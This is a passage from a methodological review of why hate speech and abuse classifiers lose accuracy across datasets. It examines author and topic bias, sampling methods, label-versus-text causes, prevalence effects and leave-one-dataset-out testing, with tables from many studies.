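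| | Recall with a random split | Recall on new authors | Macro-F1, random split | Macro-F1, new authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with decision trees | 0.64 (racist), 0.48 (sexist) | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Two-way LSTM | 0.81 (racist), 0.77 (sexist) | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

The macro-F1 scores aren't quite comparable, because the random split has three classes and the other has two. The published figures also imply that about 53% of the tweets by new authors were hateful, compared with 32% in the whole dataset. But recall doesn't depend on prevalence, and it fell sharply. Some of the drop may be due to topic, since holding out authors also holds out their favourite subjects. Eight accounts wrote all the racist tweets, and the one that wrote nearly all of them had to be in the training set.

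As a remedy, the researchers limited each author to 250 tweets per class and added the hateful tweets from the Davidson data. They then compared classifiers trained on the old and new sets, using 9,000 tweets from a 2019 competition on detecting hatred of immigrants and women. Of these tweets, 42% are hateful.

| Classifier and training set | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 (hateful) | Macro recall |
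|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with trees, old | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| LSTM with trees, new | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Two-way LSTM, old | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Two-way LSTM, new | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Arango and colleagues present the higher F1 as evidence that a better spread of authors helps. However, the retrained classifiers flag more than half of the harmless tweets, and a program that flagged every tweet would have an F1 of 0.59. Macro recall, which is 0.5 for random guessing, rose by 7 points for one classifier and fell slightly for the other.

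The remedy may also have introduced a new shortcut. The researchers took only hateful tweets from the Davidson data, so all 1,430 additions are positive, and they make up almost half of the positive class. Every Davidson tweet contains a Hatebase term. A classifier that learned to recognise Davidson tweets and label them hateful would be right about all of them in this dataset, but it would often be wrong on other data.

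### Harmless texts have an origin too

A classifier can also learn what harmless texts look like on one platform and flag whatever looks different. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, 2020) reports signs of this in 160,000 Wikipedia discussion comments labelled toxic or normal.

They sorted the comments with a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each text belongs to each group. It needs no labels. The model produced 20 topics, and the researchers grouped these by hand after reading the most typical words:

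| Topics | Share of all comments | Share of toxic comments | Share of normal comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| General conversation | 26% | 48% | 24% |
| Profanity, personal attacks, or groups often subject to abuse | 20% | 34% | 18% |
| Wikipedia matters, such as editing, sources and copyright | 54% | 18% | 58% |

The same topic model put only 21% of the normal tweets in the Founta data into the Wikipedia topics. The researchers trained BERT on comments from one group of topics at a time, keeping the number of toxic and normal comments the same. The classifier trained on the Wikipedia topics flagged far more normal tweets as toxic than the other two classifiers did. It had learned to associate harmless comments with editing an encyclopedia, so it tended to label ordinary conversation toxic.

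They then trained BERT on the full dataset, and again after removing comments on Wikipedia topics. The table gives the share of tweets in each Twitter class that each version classified correctly. BERT should flag tweets in the first four classes but not the last.

| Twitter class | All comments | Without normal comments on Wikipedia topics | Without any comments on Wikipedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|
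| Founta, abusive | 94% | 96% | 95% |
| Founta, hateful | 62% | 67% | 65% |
| Waseem, sexist | 26% | 30% | 28% |
| Waseem, racist | 35% | 40% | 32% |
| Founta, normal | 96% | 97% | 97% |

Removing the normal comments on Wikipedia topics improved the results for all five classes, while the macro-F1 on Wikipedia stayed at 0.89. A change in class balance can't easily explain this, because when the researchers varied the balance, the gains on offensive tweets came with losses on normal ones. Increasing the data from 10,000 to 30,000 comments at a fixed balance made no difference.

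Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko suggest running a topic model before annotation, so that a team can avoid paying to label texts that are useful for only one platform. Over half of the Wikipedia comments could have been left out with almost no loss, apart from 3 points on racist tweets. But the topics account for little of the failure on sexism and racism, since even the best version missed 70% of the sexist tweets and 60% of the racist ones. The researchers attribute this to the general definition of toxicity and to the small number of comments attacking particular groups.

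### A dataset built on one sentence pattern

Some teams search for a grammatical pattern to find hateful texts that contain no slurs. In 2022, Wiegand and two colleagues published a dataset of tweets in which gay people, Jews, Muslims or women are the subject of a verb with negative connotations, such as "fabricate" or "contaminate". Annotators labelled 57% of these tweets hateful.

Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias*, tested whether classifiers trained on this pattern could recognise hatred of groups in other kinds of sentence. They took tweets that another team had labelled as implicitly abusive. They asked annotators to decide which ones attacked an identity group. About half did, and nearly all the others were abusive in some other way. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

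| Classifier | In-dataset | New tweets | New tweets, the same four groups | New tweets, other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 74.3 | 53.2 | 58.3 | 52.3 |
| Random forest | 70.6 | 51.3 | 52.4 | 50.8 |
| Naive Bayes | 73.6 | 58.6 | 65.3 | 57.4 |

The classifiers lost between 15 and 21 points, which left two of them barely better than chance. Some of the hateful tweets attacked groups that the training data didn't cover, but this explains only part of the loss. Counting only hatred of the original four groups raised the scores by 1 to 7 points, which recovered about a twentieth of the loss for the random forest, a quarter for the support vector machine and just under half for naive Bayes.

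The negative tweets were not the main problem either. Hatred of a group seems harder to tell from other abuse than from harmless talk, so the researchers replaced the negative tweets with harmless ones. Naive Bayes gained about a point, while the support vector machine lost one and the random forest lost seven.

When Parent and colleagues added a fifth of the new tweets to the training data, the scores on the rest rose to between 64.5 and 71.4. They take this as confirmation that the sentence pattern caused the loss. But adding some of the new tweets would also help if the two teams had labelled differently, which the researchers consider very likely. The experiment shows that the dataset is poor training data for classifying other tweets, but the researchers never varied the sentence pattern alone.

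### Collecting texts without a word list

Wiegand and colleagues blamed topic-based sampling for much of the problem, but their six datasets also came from different platforms. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, removed this difference by sampling the same collections in two ways. They drew samples of 20,000 posts, either at random or by searching for topic words such as "immigration" and "feminism", and trained a support vector machine on each. The F1 scores are for the abusive class, on a scale from 0 to 100.

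| Collection | Sampling | Abusive | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | Random | 9.5% | 65.6 |
| Wikipedia comments | Topic words | 6.2% | 52.0 |
| Civil Comments | Random | 8.1% | 33.7 |
| Civil Comments | Topic words | 9.3% | 28.9 |
| Civil Comments | "Trump" only | 13.6% | 38.9 |

Abuse was harder to detect in the topic-based samples, as Wiegand and colleagues had found, except in the one collected by searching for "Trump". The choice of collection mattered more, with a gap of 32 points between the scores on the two random samples. All these scores are in-dataset, so they measure how hard each sample is to classify, not which sample would make the best training data for another platform.

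A purely random sample avoids topic bias, but it contains very few hateful posts. Rahman and colleagues tried a compromise called pooling, a method that researchers have long used to build test collections for search engines. They started with a large random sample of tweets and then took these steps:

1. They trained five types of classifier on each of five existing hate speech datasets, which gave 25 classifiers.
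2. Every classifier scored every tweet in the random sample.
3. A tweet entered the pool if at least one classifier gave it a score above a chosen threshold.
4. They drew 4,999 tweets at random from the pool for annotation.

Annotating only the highest-scoring tweets would have found more hate than using a lower threshold, but fewer kinds of it.

Unlike a keyword search, the method adds counterexamples that were missing from the old dataset. If a classifier trained on the Waseem tweets gives a harmless football tweet a high score, the tweet enters the pool and the annotators label it harmless. The new dataset also has a better spread of authors. Only seven of its 9,534 authors, counting those in the pilot rounds, wrote more than two of the tweets.

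To measure the effect on vocabulary, the researchers divided the number of hateful tweets without any word from a list of hate terms by the number with one. This ratio was 14.6% for the pooled dataset, 10.4% for the Founta data, and zero for datasets built entirely from keyword searches. The gain is small in absolute terms. The pooled dataset has about 85 hateful tweets without a listed term and the Founta data has about 430, although the Founta annotators had to label some 92,000 tweets to find them.

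Classifiers trained on the pooled data still depended on hate terms. BERT found 65 of the 119 hateful test tweets that contained a listed term, but only 4 of the 15 that did not. Fifteen tweets are too few for a precise estimate, but the training set had only about 70 hateful tweets without a listed term, so BERT had few such examples to learn from.

Pooling also cannot find forms of hatred that all 25 classifiers miss. Rahman and colleagues therefore tried active learning, which needs no existing datasets. They trained a classifier on a few labelled tweets, had annotators label the tweet it rated most likely to be hateful, then retrained the classifier and repeated the process. This found about 80% of the hateful tweets with half as many labels, but they ran it only on tweets that pooling had already selected.

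### Recognising the dataset itself

The most general evidence that datasets carry traces of their origin comes from images. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a classifier to identify which of 12 datasets an image came from, and it did far better than chance.

Researchers have since built much larger and more varied collections, but identifying which collection a picture came from has become easier. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a neural network on a million pictures from each of three huge collections of web images. It identified the source of new pictures 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. As a control, they divided a single collection at random into several pretend datasets. The network could then only memorise individual pictures, which became harder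 as they added more, and nothing it learned carried over to other tasks.

High accuracy in this game can come from something other than what the pictures show. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that networks mostly detect a picture's original size from the faint marks left by resizing it to a standard size. They made 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in one of the three collections. Networks trained on real pictures assigned 75% to 83% of the textures to that collection. Networks trained only on the marks left by resizing reached 88% to 89% accuracy, slightly more than networks trained on the pictures themselves.

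To measure differences in content, Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped the pictures by visual similarity without using the dataset names. The groups matched the three collections only 47% of the time, and the researchers conclude that differences in content are small. But the groups may reflect other distinctions, such as whether a picture shows people or a landscape. A simple classifier trained on the same visual features identified the right collection 67% of the time, so the features contain information about the source, though it is unclear how much of that information concerns content.

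A text classifier can use a text's origin as a shortcut to its label when the classes in its training data come from different sources. If all the training texts come from the same source, recognising that source doesn't help it tell the classes apart. Many of the human texts in PAN CLEF come from old novels, for example, so old-fashioned prose is a sign of human authorship in that dataset. A detector of malicious prompts could learn a similar shortcut if its attacks came from one website and its harmless prompts from another.

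People who write texts for a dataset can also write differently for each class. In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the second sentences for one widely used dataset and often created contradictions by adding words such as "nobody" or "no". Gururangan and colleagues showed in 2018 that a classifier that never saw the first sentence could still choose the right answer for about 67% of the pairs, twice as often as by guessing.

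### Machine-written training texts

Training texts can also come from a language model, which teams increasingly use when they lack labelled data. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (Pecher, Cegin and colleagues, 2026) compared such texts with human-labelled ones as training data for classifying sentiment, topics and users' intentions in 11 languages. A large Llama 3 model, given ten real examples each time, wrote up to 200 texts per class. The same model then filtered out unsuitable texts, and the researchers checked some by hand. They trained a multilingual relative of BERT on each kind of text and repeated every experiment 20 times.

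With up to about 100 training texts, human-labelled and machine-written texts worked about equally well. Beyond that, accuracy kept rising with human-labelled texts but levelled off with machine-written ones. At 400 texts, the gap was up to 10 percentage points in languages with little or moderate training data, such as Welsh and Thai, and up to 5 in English and German. Training on machine-written texts also failed more often and was more sensitive to the settings.

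Pecher and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of variety in the machine-written texts, and note that they did nothing to encourage it. The human-labelled texts also came from the same datasets as the test texts, so some of the gap may be the ordinary loss from training on a different source. None of the tasks involved abuse, so the gap could be quite different for hate speech.

In this experiment the language model wrote the texts for every class, so a machine-like style could not reveal the label. If a team used a language model only to add hateful examples to a set of real posts, that style would reveal the label, and a classifier could learn to rely on it.

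### When a feature of the source is a real signal

A detector of AI-generated text should look for a machine-like style. Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on why it predicts the label and whether it will still predict it in the texts people use the classifier on.

Words about particular groups are a difficult case. Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, trained classifiers on hate speech against one group and tested them on hate speech against others. For every group, they drew equally from the same four datasets and fixed the share of hateful texts at 30%, so differences in dataset or prevalence could not explain the results. F1 on hateful texts often dropped from over 70 to under 40. Classifiers transferred better between groups of the same kind, such as two ethnic groups, than from ethnic or religious groups to groups defined by gender or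 sexuality.

Many of the words that Yoder and colleagues found typical of hatred against a group refer to stereotypes about the group or to its history of oppression. These words are real evidence, and a classifier without them would miss hateful posts. The remedy for poor transfer is to add posts about other groups rather than remove these words. A group's name is less reliable evidence, because people mention it for many reasons. Almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" in the Warner data are in abusive posts, but that share reflects how the dataset's creators chose the texts.

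Swear words are a lasting signal of abusive language, because rudeness is part of what the label means. This helps explain why the Wikipedia classifier found 94% of the abusive Founta tweets. But it relied too heavily on swear words, and correctly classified only 26% of the few dozen normal tweets that the topic model assigned to the most profane topic.

Information about authors, such as their earlier posts, can be useful to a platform that sees the same accounts every day, and Arango and colleagues argue that hate speech detection should take users into account. The organisers of the 2019 competition disagreed and declined to share information about authors, partly for privacy and partly because they thought detection should focus on language. In the Waseem data, what a classifier learns about three accounts is of little use for classifying other people's posts.

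Even the weight on "football" would be right if the team in the example used its classifier to sort the remaining results of the same search, because about 80% of the tweets with that word would be abusive, as in the training data. The classifier would go wrong only when someone applied it to the rest of the platform.

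## Did the labels or the texts cause the loss?

Most papers cannot show whether unfamiliar texts or different labelling rules caused a cross-dataset loss, because two datasets built by different teams usually differ in platform, period, search terms, guidelines, annotators and prevalence all at once. Gröndahl and colleagues, for instance, suggested that the losses in their 2018 grid may have arisen because the datasets had too few words in common or because they contained different kinds of hate speech, and their results fit both explanations.

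A classifier trained on the Waseem tweets could do badly on the Davidson tweets because of the labels or the texts. In *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, Yin and Zubiaga point out that Waseem's guidelines treat a racist or sexist slur as grounds for calling a tweet hateful, whereas Davidson's crowd workers were told that an offensive word was not enough. They conclude that such differences create essentially different tasks. But the texts differ too, because the two teams used different search terms and a handful of accounts wrote most of Waseem's hateful tweets.

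### Crossing texts with guidelines

To separate the causes, researchers would need labels for both sets of texts under both sets of guidelines. Call the texts A and B and the guidelines 1 and 2. The existing datasets are A1 and B2, so the researchers would have to add A2 and B1. Suppose a classifier trained on A1 has these accuracies on held-out texts:

| | Guidelines 1 | Guidelines 2 |
|---|---|---|
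| Texts A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Texts B | 0.84 | 0.70 |

An ordinary cross-dataset test gives only the 0.90 and the 0.70. The other two cells let us divide the 20-point loss between the guidelines and the texts. Changing the guidelines first lowers the score by 10 points, and then changing the texts lowers it by another 10. In the opposite order, changing the texts lowers it by 6 points and changing the guidelines by 14. The results differ because the new guidelines lower the score more on texts B than on texts A, so there is no single correct split. Averaging the two orders attributes 12 points to the guidelines and 8 to the texts.

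If a new group labels texts A under guidelines 2, some of its labels will differ from the old ones just because different people made them. The experiment therefore needs a control in which new annotators from the same pool relabel texts A under guidelines 1. It also needs recall and false positive rates as well as a single score, because broader guidelines raise the prevalence of positive labels.

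The studies that come nearest to this design each fill in part of the table.

### The same texts under different instructions

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) kept the texts and definitions fixed and varied only the layout of the labelling task. They used 3,000 Davidson tweets and randomly assigned 917 crowd workers to five layouts. In each layout, three workers labelled each tweet, saying whether it was hate speech and whether it was offensive. The researchers then trained BERT on the labels from each layout. The last two columns give macro recall on test labels from all five layouts combined.

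| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hateful | Macro recall, offensive | Macro recall, hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 0.772 | 0.690 |
| Two screens, hate first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 0.792 | 0.704 |
| Two screens, offence first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 0.802 | 0.681 |
| All tweets for hate, then all for offence | 54.4% | 33.5% | 0.797 | 0.701 |
| All tweets for offence, then all for hate | 59.0% | 31.8% | 0.794 | 0.696 |

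The layout changed many labels. For hate speech, the majority labels from any two layouts agreed with an alpha of only 0.48 to 0.60. Some of that disagreement would have appeared between any two groups of three people even with the same layout, but the experiment didn't repeat a layout, so we can't tell how much.

Even so, the classifiers did no better on labels collected with the layout they were trained on than on labels from the other layouts. Their predictions also agreed with one another more than the majority labels did, with an alpha of 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech. Training seems to have averaged out much of the variation between individual annotators. A different layout can make a dataset easier or harder, but here it did not produce the usual pattern of high scores within a dataset and low scores across datasets.

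Language models make much larger experiments of this kind possible. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets three times under each of 12 task designs, producing about 756,000 labels for hate speech alone. The human annotators had supplied 44,900. A team could use models to fill all four cells of the crossed design, but the results would show how models apply guidelines, and people may apply them differently.

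Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Harmful Language Datasets*, varied the definition given to annotators. They collected 1,000 texts from four sources: the Davidson data for hate speech, the Davidson data for offensive language, the Kumar data from Facebook (labelled for aggression) and the Kaggle comments from Wikipedia. Half the texts were positive under their original labels. Crowd workers relabelled them using definitions of toxic, hateful, offensive and abusive language, and a fifth definition that accepted any of the four. The examples in the instructions stayed the same. The researchers then trained a BERT classifier on other texts from each source, with the original labels, and scored it against both the original and the new labels.

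These are the accuracies of the classifier trained on Davidson hate speech:

| Test labels | Davidson, hate | Davidson, offensive | Kumar | Kaggle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Toxic | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Hateful | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Offensive | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Abusive | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Any of the four | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

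At first, the labels seem to matter far more than the texts. With the original labels, moving to another source lowered this classifier's score by at most 7 points, even though both the texts and the labelling rules changed. Relabelling the texts from its own source lowered the score by up to 19 points.

But the "hateful" row is close to the missing control, because Korre and colleagues took that definition from Davidson and colleagues. If definitions were the main cause, accuracy on the Davidson hate speech texts should have held up best under the Davidson definition. It fell by 18 points, three times as much as under the broadest definition. Something else about the new labels must explain this, such as the annotators, the examples in the instructions, or the form of the question. (The original workers chose among three categories, and the new ones answered yes or no.)

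Average accuracy across all four classifiers and all four sources was also higher under the broad definitions. It was 0.73 under the broadest definition and 0.70 for toxicity, compared with 0.62 for each of the other three. Average accuracy against the original labels was also 0.73. Korre and colleagues suggest that broad definitions are easier for people and models to apply, or that they happen to match the training labels better. Another possibility is that the crowd workers marked fewer texts as positive under the narrower definitions, while the classifiers, trained on balanced data, still flagged about half. The classifier trained on the Kumar data is an exception, since its accuracy on its own source fell from 0.68 to 0.47 under the broadest definition.

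Agreement among the new annotators was low. Even the two definitions with the most consistent results had an alpha below 0.5, so another group of annotators might have produced noticeably different labels. The researchers also changed only the test labels, so the experiment cannot show how well a classifier would have done if its training labels had followed the new definition too.

*DefVerify* offers indirect evidence from existing datasets. It took classifiers trained on one dataset and measured how many of the hateful texts in the others they found. Classifiers did not tend to do better when the two datasets had similar definitions. The texts also differed, so this does not rule out an effect of definitions, but it suggests that similar written definitions are a poor guide to how well a classifier will transfer.

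### Similar guidelines, different texts

GermEval, a series of German competitions, comes closer to the other half of the design, in which the guidelines stay the same and the texts change. The 2018 and 2019 datasets both consist of tweets annotated under the same guidelines. The 2018 tweets came mainly from the far right and often concerned migration, while the 2019 organisers added far-left and antisemitic tweets. The 2021 dataset has similar guidelines but consists of comments on a talk show's Facebook page.

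In *Generalizability of Abusive Language Detection Models on Homogeneous German Datasets*, Seemann, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained five types of classifier on the 2018 data and tested them on all three datasets and on the German part of HASOC, which comes from a different competition. The table gives macro-F1, averaged over the five types, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test set | Trained on GermEval 2018 | Trained on the test set's own dataset |
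|---|---|---|
| GermEval 2018 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| GermEval 2019 | 62.6 | 63.6 |
| GermEval 2021 | 55.3 | 57.1 |
| HASOC | 55.4 | 49.2 |

With the same guidelines and platform, the change of topics and authors lowered scores by about a point. Combining the 2018 and 2019 training data raised scores on both test sets by about 3 points. These results are good evidence that a moderate change of texts does little harm when the labelling rules stay fixed. The evidence is imperfect because some of the 2019 training tweets came from the same collection effort as the 2018 ones.

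On the 2021 comments, the 2018 classifiers score 9.5 points lower than on their own dataset, but less than 2 points lower than classifiers trained on the 2021 data. Seemann and colleagues describe the transfer as only partial, but most of the drop therefore comes from the 2021 comments being hard to classify, whatever the training data. It is unclear why the 2018 classifiers did better on HASOC than HASOC's own classifiers, which found almost none of the abusive posts. The researchers suspected that HASOC's training set contained too few abusive posts. But when they balanced it with abusive posts from GermEval, the classifiers got better at finding abuse while the average macro-F1 fell from 49.2 to 44.4.

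Seemann and colleagues name three possible causes for the weaker results on the 2021 comments: a different platform, a longer list of abuse types, and annotators who read each comment in its thread. The dataset contains only the comments, so even a classifier that has learned the annotators' rules perfectly might be unable to apply them to a sarcastic reply, because its input doesn't include what the reply refers to.

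The researchers read some of the errors and concluded that many of the missed toxic comments looked harmless without their context. But this part of their analysis seems to contain a mistake. They list 464 toxic comments that a classifier trained on all three datasets missed but the 2021 classifier found. The test set has 944 comments, and about 35% of the dataset is toxic, so only about 330 of them should be toxic. The researchers also report a negative correlation between the classifier's decisions and the labels, which is impossible with its macro-F1 of 57. They most likely swapped the two labels, in which case many of the "toxic" comments that looked harmless to them had been labelled harmless.

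The same team reviewed nine English and German datasets, including these four, OLID and the Davidson tweets. In *The problem of varying annotations to identify abusive language in social media*, Seemann, Lee and colleagues (2023) say that data and models are hard to share because there is no standard definition. The definitions conflict. The HASOC rules class a threat of violence as offensive but not hateful, while Davidson and colleagues count some threats as hate speech. HatEval, the dataset from the 2019 competition, covers only hatred of women and immigrants, so abuse of anyone else is labelled negative.

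The review also suggests that shared definitions would not be enough. The researchers read 500 texts from each dataset and noted labels that seemed to break the dataset's own guidelines or that they could not decide on. These made up from 0.8% of the labels in GermEval 2018 to 25% in the English part of HASOC. In the German part of HASOC the figure was 2%, although the annotators for both languages had the same brief guidelines. These are one team's judgements, but such a wide gap between two groups of annotators is hard to attribute to the definition.

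Another finding from the review could support either explanation. In HatEval, every tweet with the hashtag #buildthatwall is labelled "hate speech". The annotators may have considered the slogan itself hateful, which would be a labelling rule, or the tweets collected with it may all have been hateful for other reasons, which would be a peculiarity of the texts. Only labelling other tweets with the hashtag could settle the question.

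The review tests transfer only on the three GermEval datasets, whose definitions are among the most alike, so it cannot show how much conflicting definitions lower scores. With three simple types of classifier, those trained on the 2018 data scored 3.2 points lower on the 2021 data than those trained on the 2021 data. In the opposite direction, the gap was 8.2 points. The difference between the two sets of guidelines is the same in both directions, so it does not alone explain why one direction is so much worse.

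### Comparing errors on shared texts

When nobody can relabel the data, a statistical method can make a rougher separation. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the classifier's errors on the kinds of text that occur in both datasets. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of text x in the source and target, they define a shared distribution proportional to

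p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is high only for texts that are common in both. With equally large samples from the two datasets, the procedure is as follows:

1. Measure the classifier's error rate on held-out source texts and on labelled target texts.
2. Train a second classifier to tell source texts from target texts, without using the labels. Let t(x) be its probability that text x comes from the target.
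3. Give each source text the weight t(x) and each target text the weight 1 − t(x), so that texts typical of only one dataset count for little.
4. Calculate the weighted error rate on the source texts, and then on the target texts. These estimate the error on the shared distribution under the source labels and under the target labels.
5. Put the four error rates in order and subtract each from the next.

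Suppose the source consists of posts about football and politics, and the target also has posts about gaming.

| Topic | Share of source | Share of target | Share of shared distribution | Error, source labels | Error, target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 75% | 25% | 60% | 4% | 14% |
| Politics | 25% | 25% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Gaming | 0% | 50% | 0% | | 40% |

The error rate is 8.0% on the source and 31.0% on the target. On the shared distribution it is 10.4% with the source labels and 20.4% with the target labels. Of the 23-point rise, 2.4 points come from the shared distribution having more political posts, which were already hard to classify. Another 10 points arise because the labels differ on the same kinds of post, and the remaining 10.6 arise mainly because gaming posts are unfamiliar.

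The last part can still include the effect of a difference in labelling. Errors on gaming posts are measured against the target team's labels, and the source team labelled no gaming posts. If the two teams would have disagreed about these posts too, the method counts the extra errors as an effect of the texts. Only the crossed design, with gaming posts labelled under the source guidelines, would reveal this.

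The method needs labelled texts from the target dataset, though fewer than training a new classifier would. The two datasets must also overlap, because if the second classifier can almost always tell them apart, nearly all the weights are close to zero and the result depends on a few unusual texts. Two text datasets rarely contain the same posts, so researchers have to compare summaries of the texts, such as their topics or a neural network's internal features. Two posts with the same summary may still differ in ways that affect the label.

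A missing feature can be mistaken for a change in how the labels were assigned. Cai and colleagues used census data to train a model to predict employment in West Virginia, leaving out people's education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the drop to a change in the relation between the features and the outcome. The definition of employment had not changed, but people in Maryland had more education, and adding education as a feature raised the accuracy there to 70%. Similarly, the thread missing from the GermEval comments could make it look as if the annotators' rules had changed.

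Cai and colleagues also used the method to examine a satellite image classifier trained to make its features look alike in the source and target. Compared with an ordinary classifier, it lost less performance to differences in the features but more to differences in the relation between features and labels, so it did no better overall. Zhao and colleagues had demonstrated this problem with their two sets of numbers.

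An average can hide a large loss of accuracy on one kind of example, so Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, look for the subgroups most affected. Their method first tests whether any subgroup above a chosen size has lost more than a chosen amount of accuracy, either because its mix of examples changed or because the outcomes for similar examples changed. If so, further tests check which features could explain the loss.

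In one trial, a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital lost 6.1 points of accuracy when Singh and colleagues moved it to a second hospital. In a subgroup with 42% of the second hospital's patients, it lost 15.4 points. The tests identified the number of emergency visits as a possible cause of both kinds of change. The researchers then found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records in different ways. Once they corrected the number, changes in the mix of patients no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup.

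The second round flags every explanation that the data do not rule out, so a small dataset may leave many candidates. For text, researchers must also choose the features. Singh and colleagues used 768 numbers calculated from each comment to detect drops in accuracy on Civil Comments. To explain such a drop in terms a person could act on, a researcher would first have to define concepts such as sarcasm or the group under attack, and measure them in every text.

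### A loss attributed to annotation standards

*The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* gives a more confident answer. The researchers trained a multilingual version of BERT on OLID, which is in English, and tested it on MLMA without further training. Its macro-F1 was 0.795 on OLID, and on MLMA it was 0.431 in English, 0.366 in French and 0.254 in Arabic. The researchers call the 36-point drop in English the dataset effect, and the further drops of 7 points in French and 18 in Arabic the language effect. They attribute the dataset effect mainly to annotation standards, because MLMA includes a lot of indirect discrimination without swear words, whereas OLID emphasises direct insults and profanity.

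Texts that discriminate indirectly also differ in kind, so the same explanation could support either the labels or the texts as the cause. The share of offensive texts also differs greatly, with 88.2% of the test texts in the English part of MLMA being offensive, compared with 28% in OLID.

The following calculation, which is not in the paper, estimates how much of the drop the prevalence could cause by itself. It assumes that the classifier's recall and false positive rate are the same on both datasets. The OLID test set has 860 tweets, of which 240 are offensive and 620 are not. The paper gives a recall of 67.9% on the offensive tweets, so the classifier found 163 and missed 77. If FP is the number of harmless tweets it flagged, the two F1 scores are

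F1 (offensive) = 326 / (403 + FP)

F1 (not offensive) = (1,240 − 2 FP) / (1,317 − FP)

The two F1 scores average 0.795 when there are about 62 false positives, a false positive rate of 10%. In 1,000 texts with the same share of offensive texts as English MLMA, a classifier with the same error rates would find 599 of the 882 offensive texts and wrongly flag 12 of the 118 harmless ones. The F1 for offensive texts would rise from 0.70 to 0.80, but the F1 for harmless texts would fall from 0.89 to 0.42, because the 283 missed offensive texts far outnumber the 106 harmless texts that the classifier correctly labels harmless. The macro-F1 would fall from 0.795 to 0.61.

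Prevalence alone could therefore account for about half of the drop, 18 of the 36 points. The actual score of 0.431 is lower than the 0.47 that a program would get by flagging everything, so the classifier's error rates must have changed too. If the false positive rate stayed at 10%, recall must have fallen to about 0.41. If recall stayed the same, the false positive rate must have risen to about 0.82.

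The second case would undermine the estimate. With a false positive rate of 0.82, the macro-F1 on OLID would be only 0.32, and the higher prevalence in MLMA would then raise it to 0.43. The first case is more plausible if MLMA really contains a lot of abuse without swear words. As in the crossed design, the size of each effect depends on which change comes first, so in the first case prevalence accounts for between half and two thirds of the drop.

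The same calculation changes the comparison between languages, because the French and Arabic parts of MLMA have fewer offensive texts than the English part.

| Part of MLMA | Offensive | Macro-F1 expected from prevalence alone | Actual macro-F1 | Remaining drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.2% | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| French | 79.6% | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Arabic | 72.7% | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.47 |

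After this adjustment, the dataset effect is 18 points, and the change of language adds about 14 points for French and 29 for Arabic. The language effect would then be larger than the dataset effect for Arabic, although the researchers conclude that the dataset effect far exceeds the language effect.

Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers do treat class balance as a main factor. When they added MLMA texts to the training data, scores improved most in Arabic, the most balanced of the three languages, and least in English. But three languages would fall into that order by chance one time in six, and Arabic also started with the lowest score, so it had the most room to improve.

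Some of the remaining loss may come from how the researchers converted the labels. MLMA's annotators could label a text as normal, offensive, abusive, hateful, disrespectful or fearful, or as a combination of these. The researchers counted every text as offensive unless its only label was "normal", so a text labelled only "fearful" became a positive example. Rescoring the same predictions with only "offensive", "abusive" and "hateful" as positive would change the labels but not the texts, and would need no new annotation.

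## Which tests reveal the problem before a classifier is used?

Developers who train a classifier on several public datasets already have the data for a first test of whether it will do worse on new data. Such a test can take much less work than finding out why the classifier does worse, which usually requires new annotation.

### Holding out a whole dataset

Researchers usually test a classifier trained on several datasets by cross-validation. They pool and shuffle the texts, split them into parts, and test on each part in turn after training on the rest. Every part contains texts from every dataset, so the test texts always come from the same platforms, searches and annotators as the training texts.

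Leave-one-dataset-out testing divides the data by source instead:

1. Set aside one dataset.
2. Choose the classifier's settings using only the other datasets, for example by holding out each of them in turn.
3. Train the classifier on those other datasets.
4. Score it on the dataset set aside in step 1.
5. Repeat for every dataset, and report each result as well as the average.

The division is not random, so the result cannot depend on a lucky split, as *Beyond the Fold* (2026) points out for classifiers of facial movements.

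Step 2 is easy to get wrong. A developer who picks the settings that work best on the held-out dataset has used its labels, so it no longer counts as new. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method for handling new kinds of data is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. In its comparison of such methods on seven datasets under the same conditions, careful ordinary training matched the best of them.

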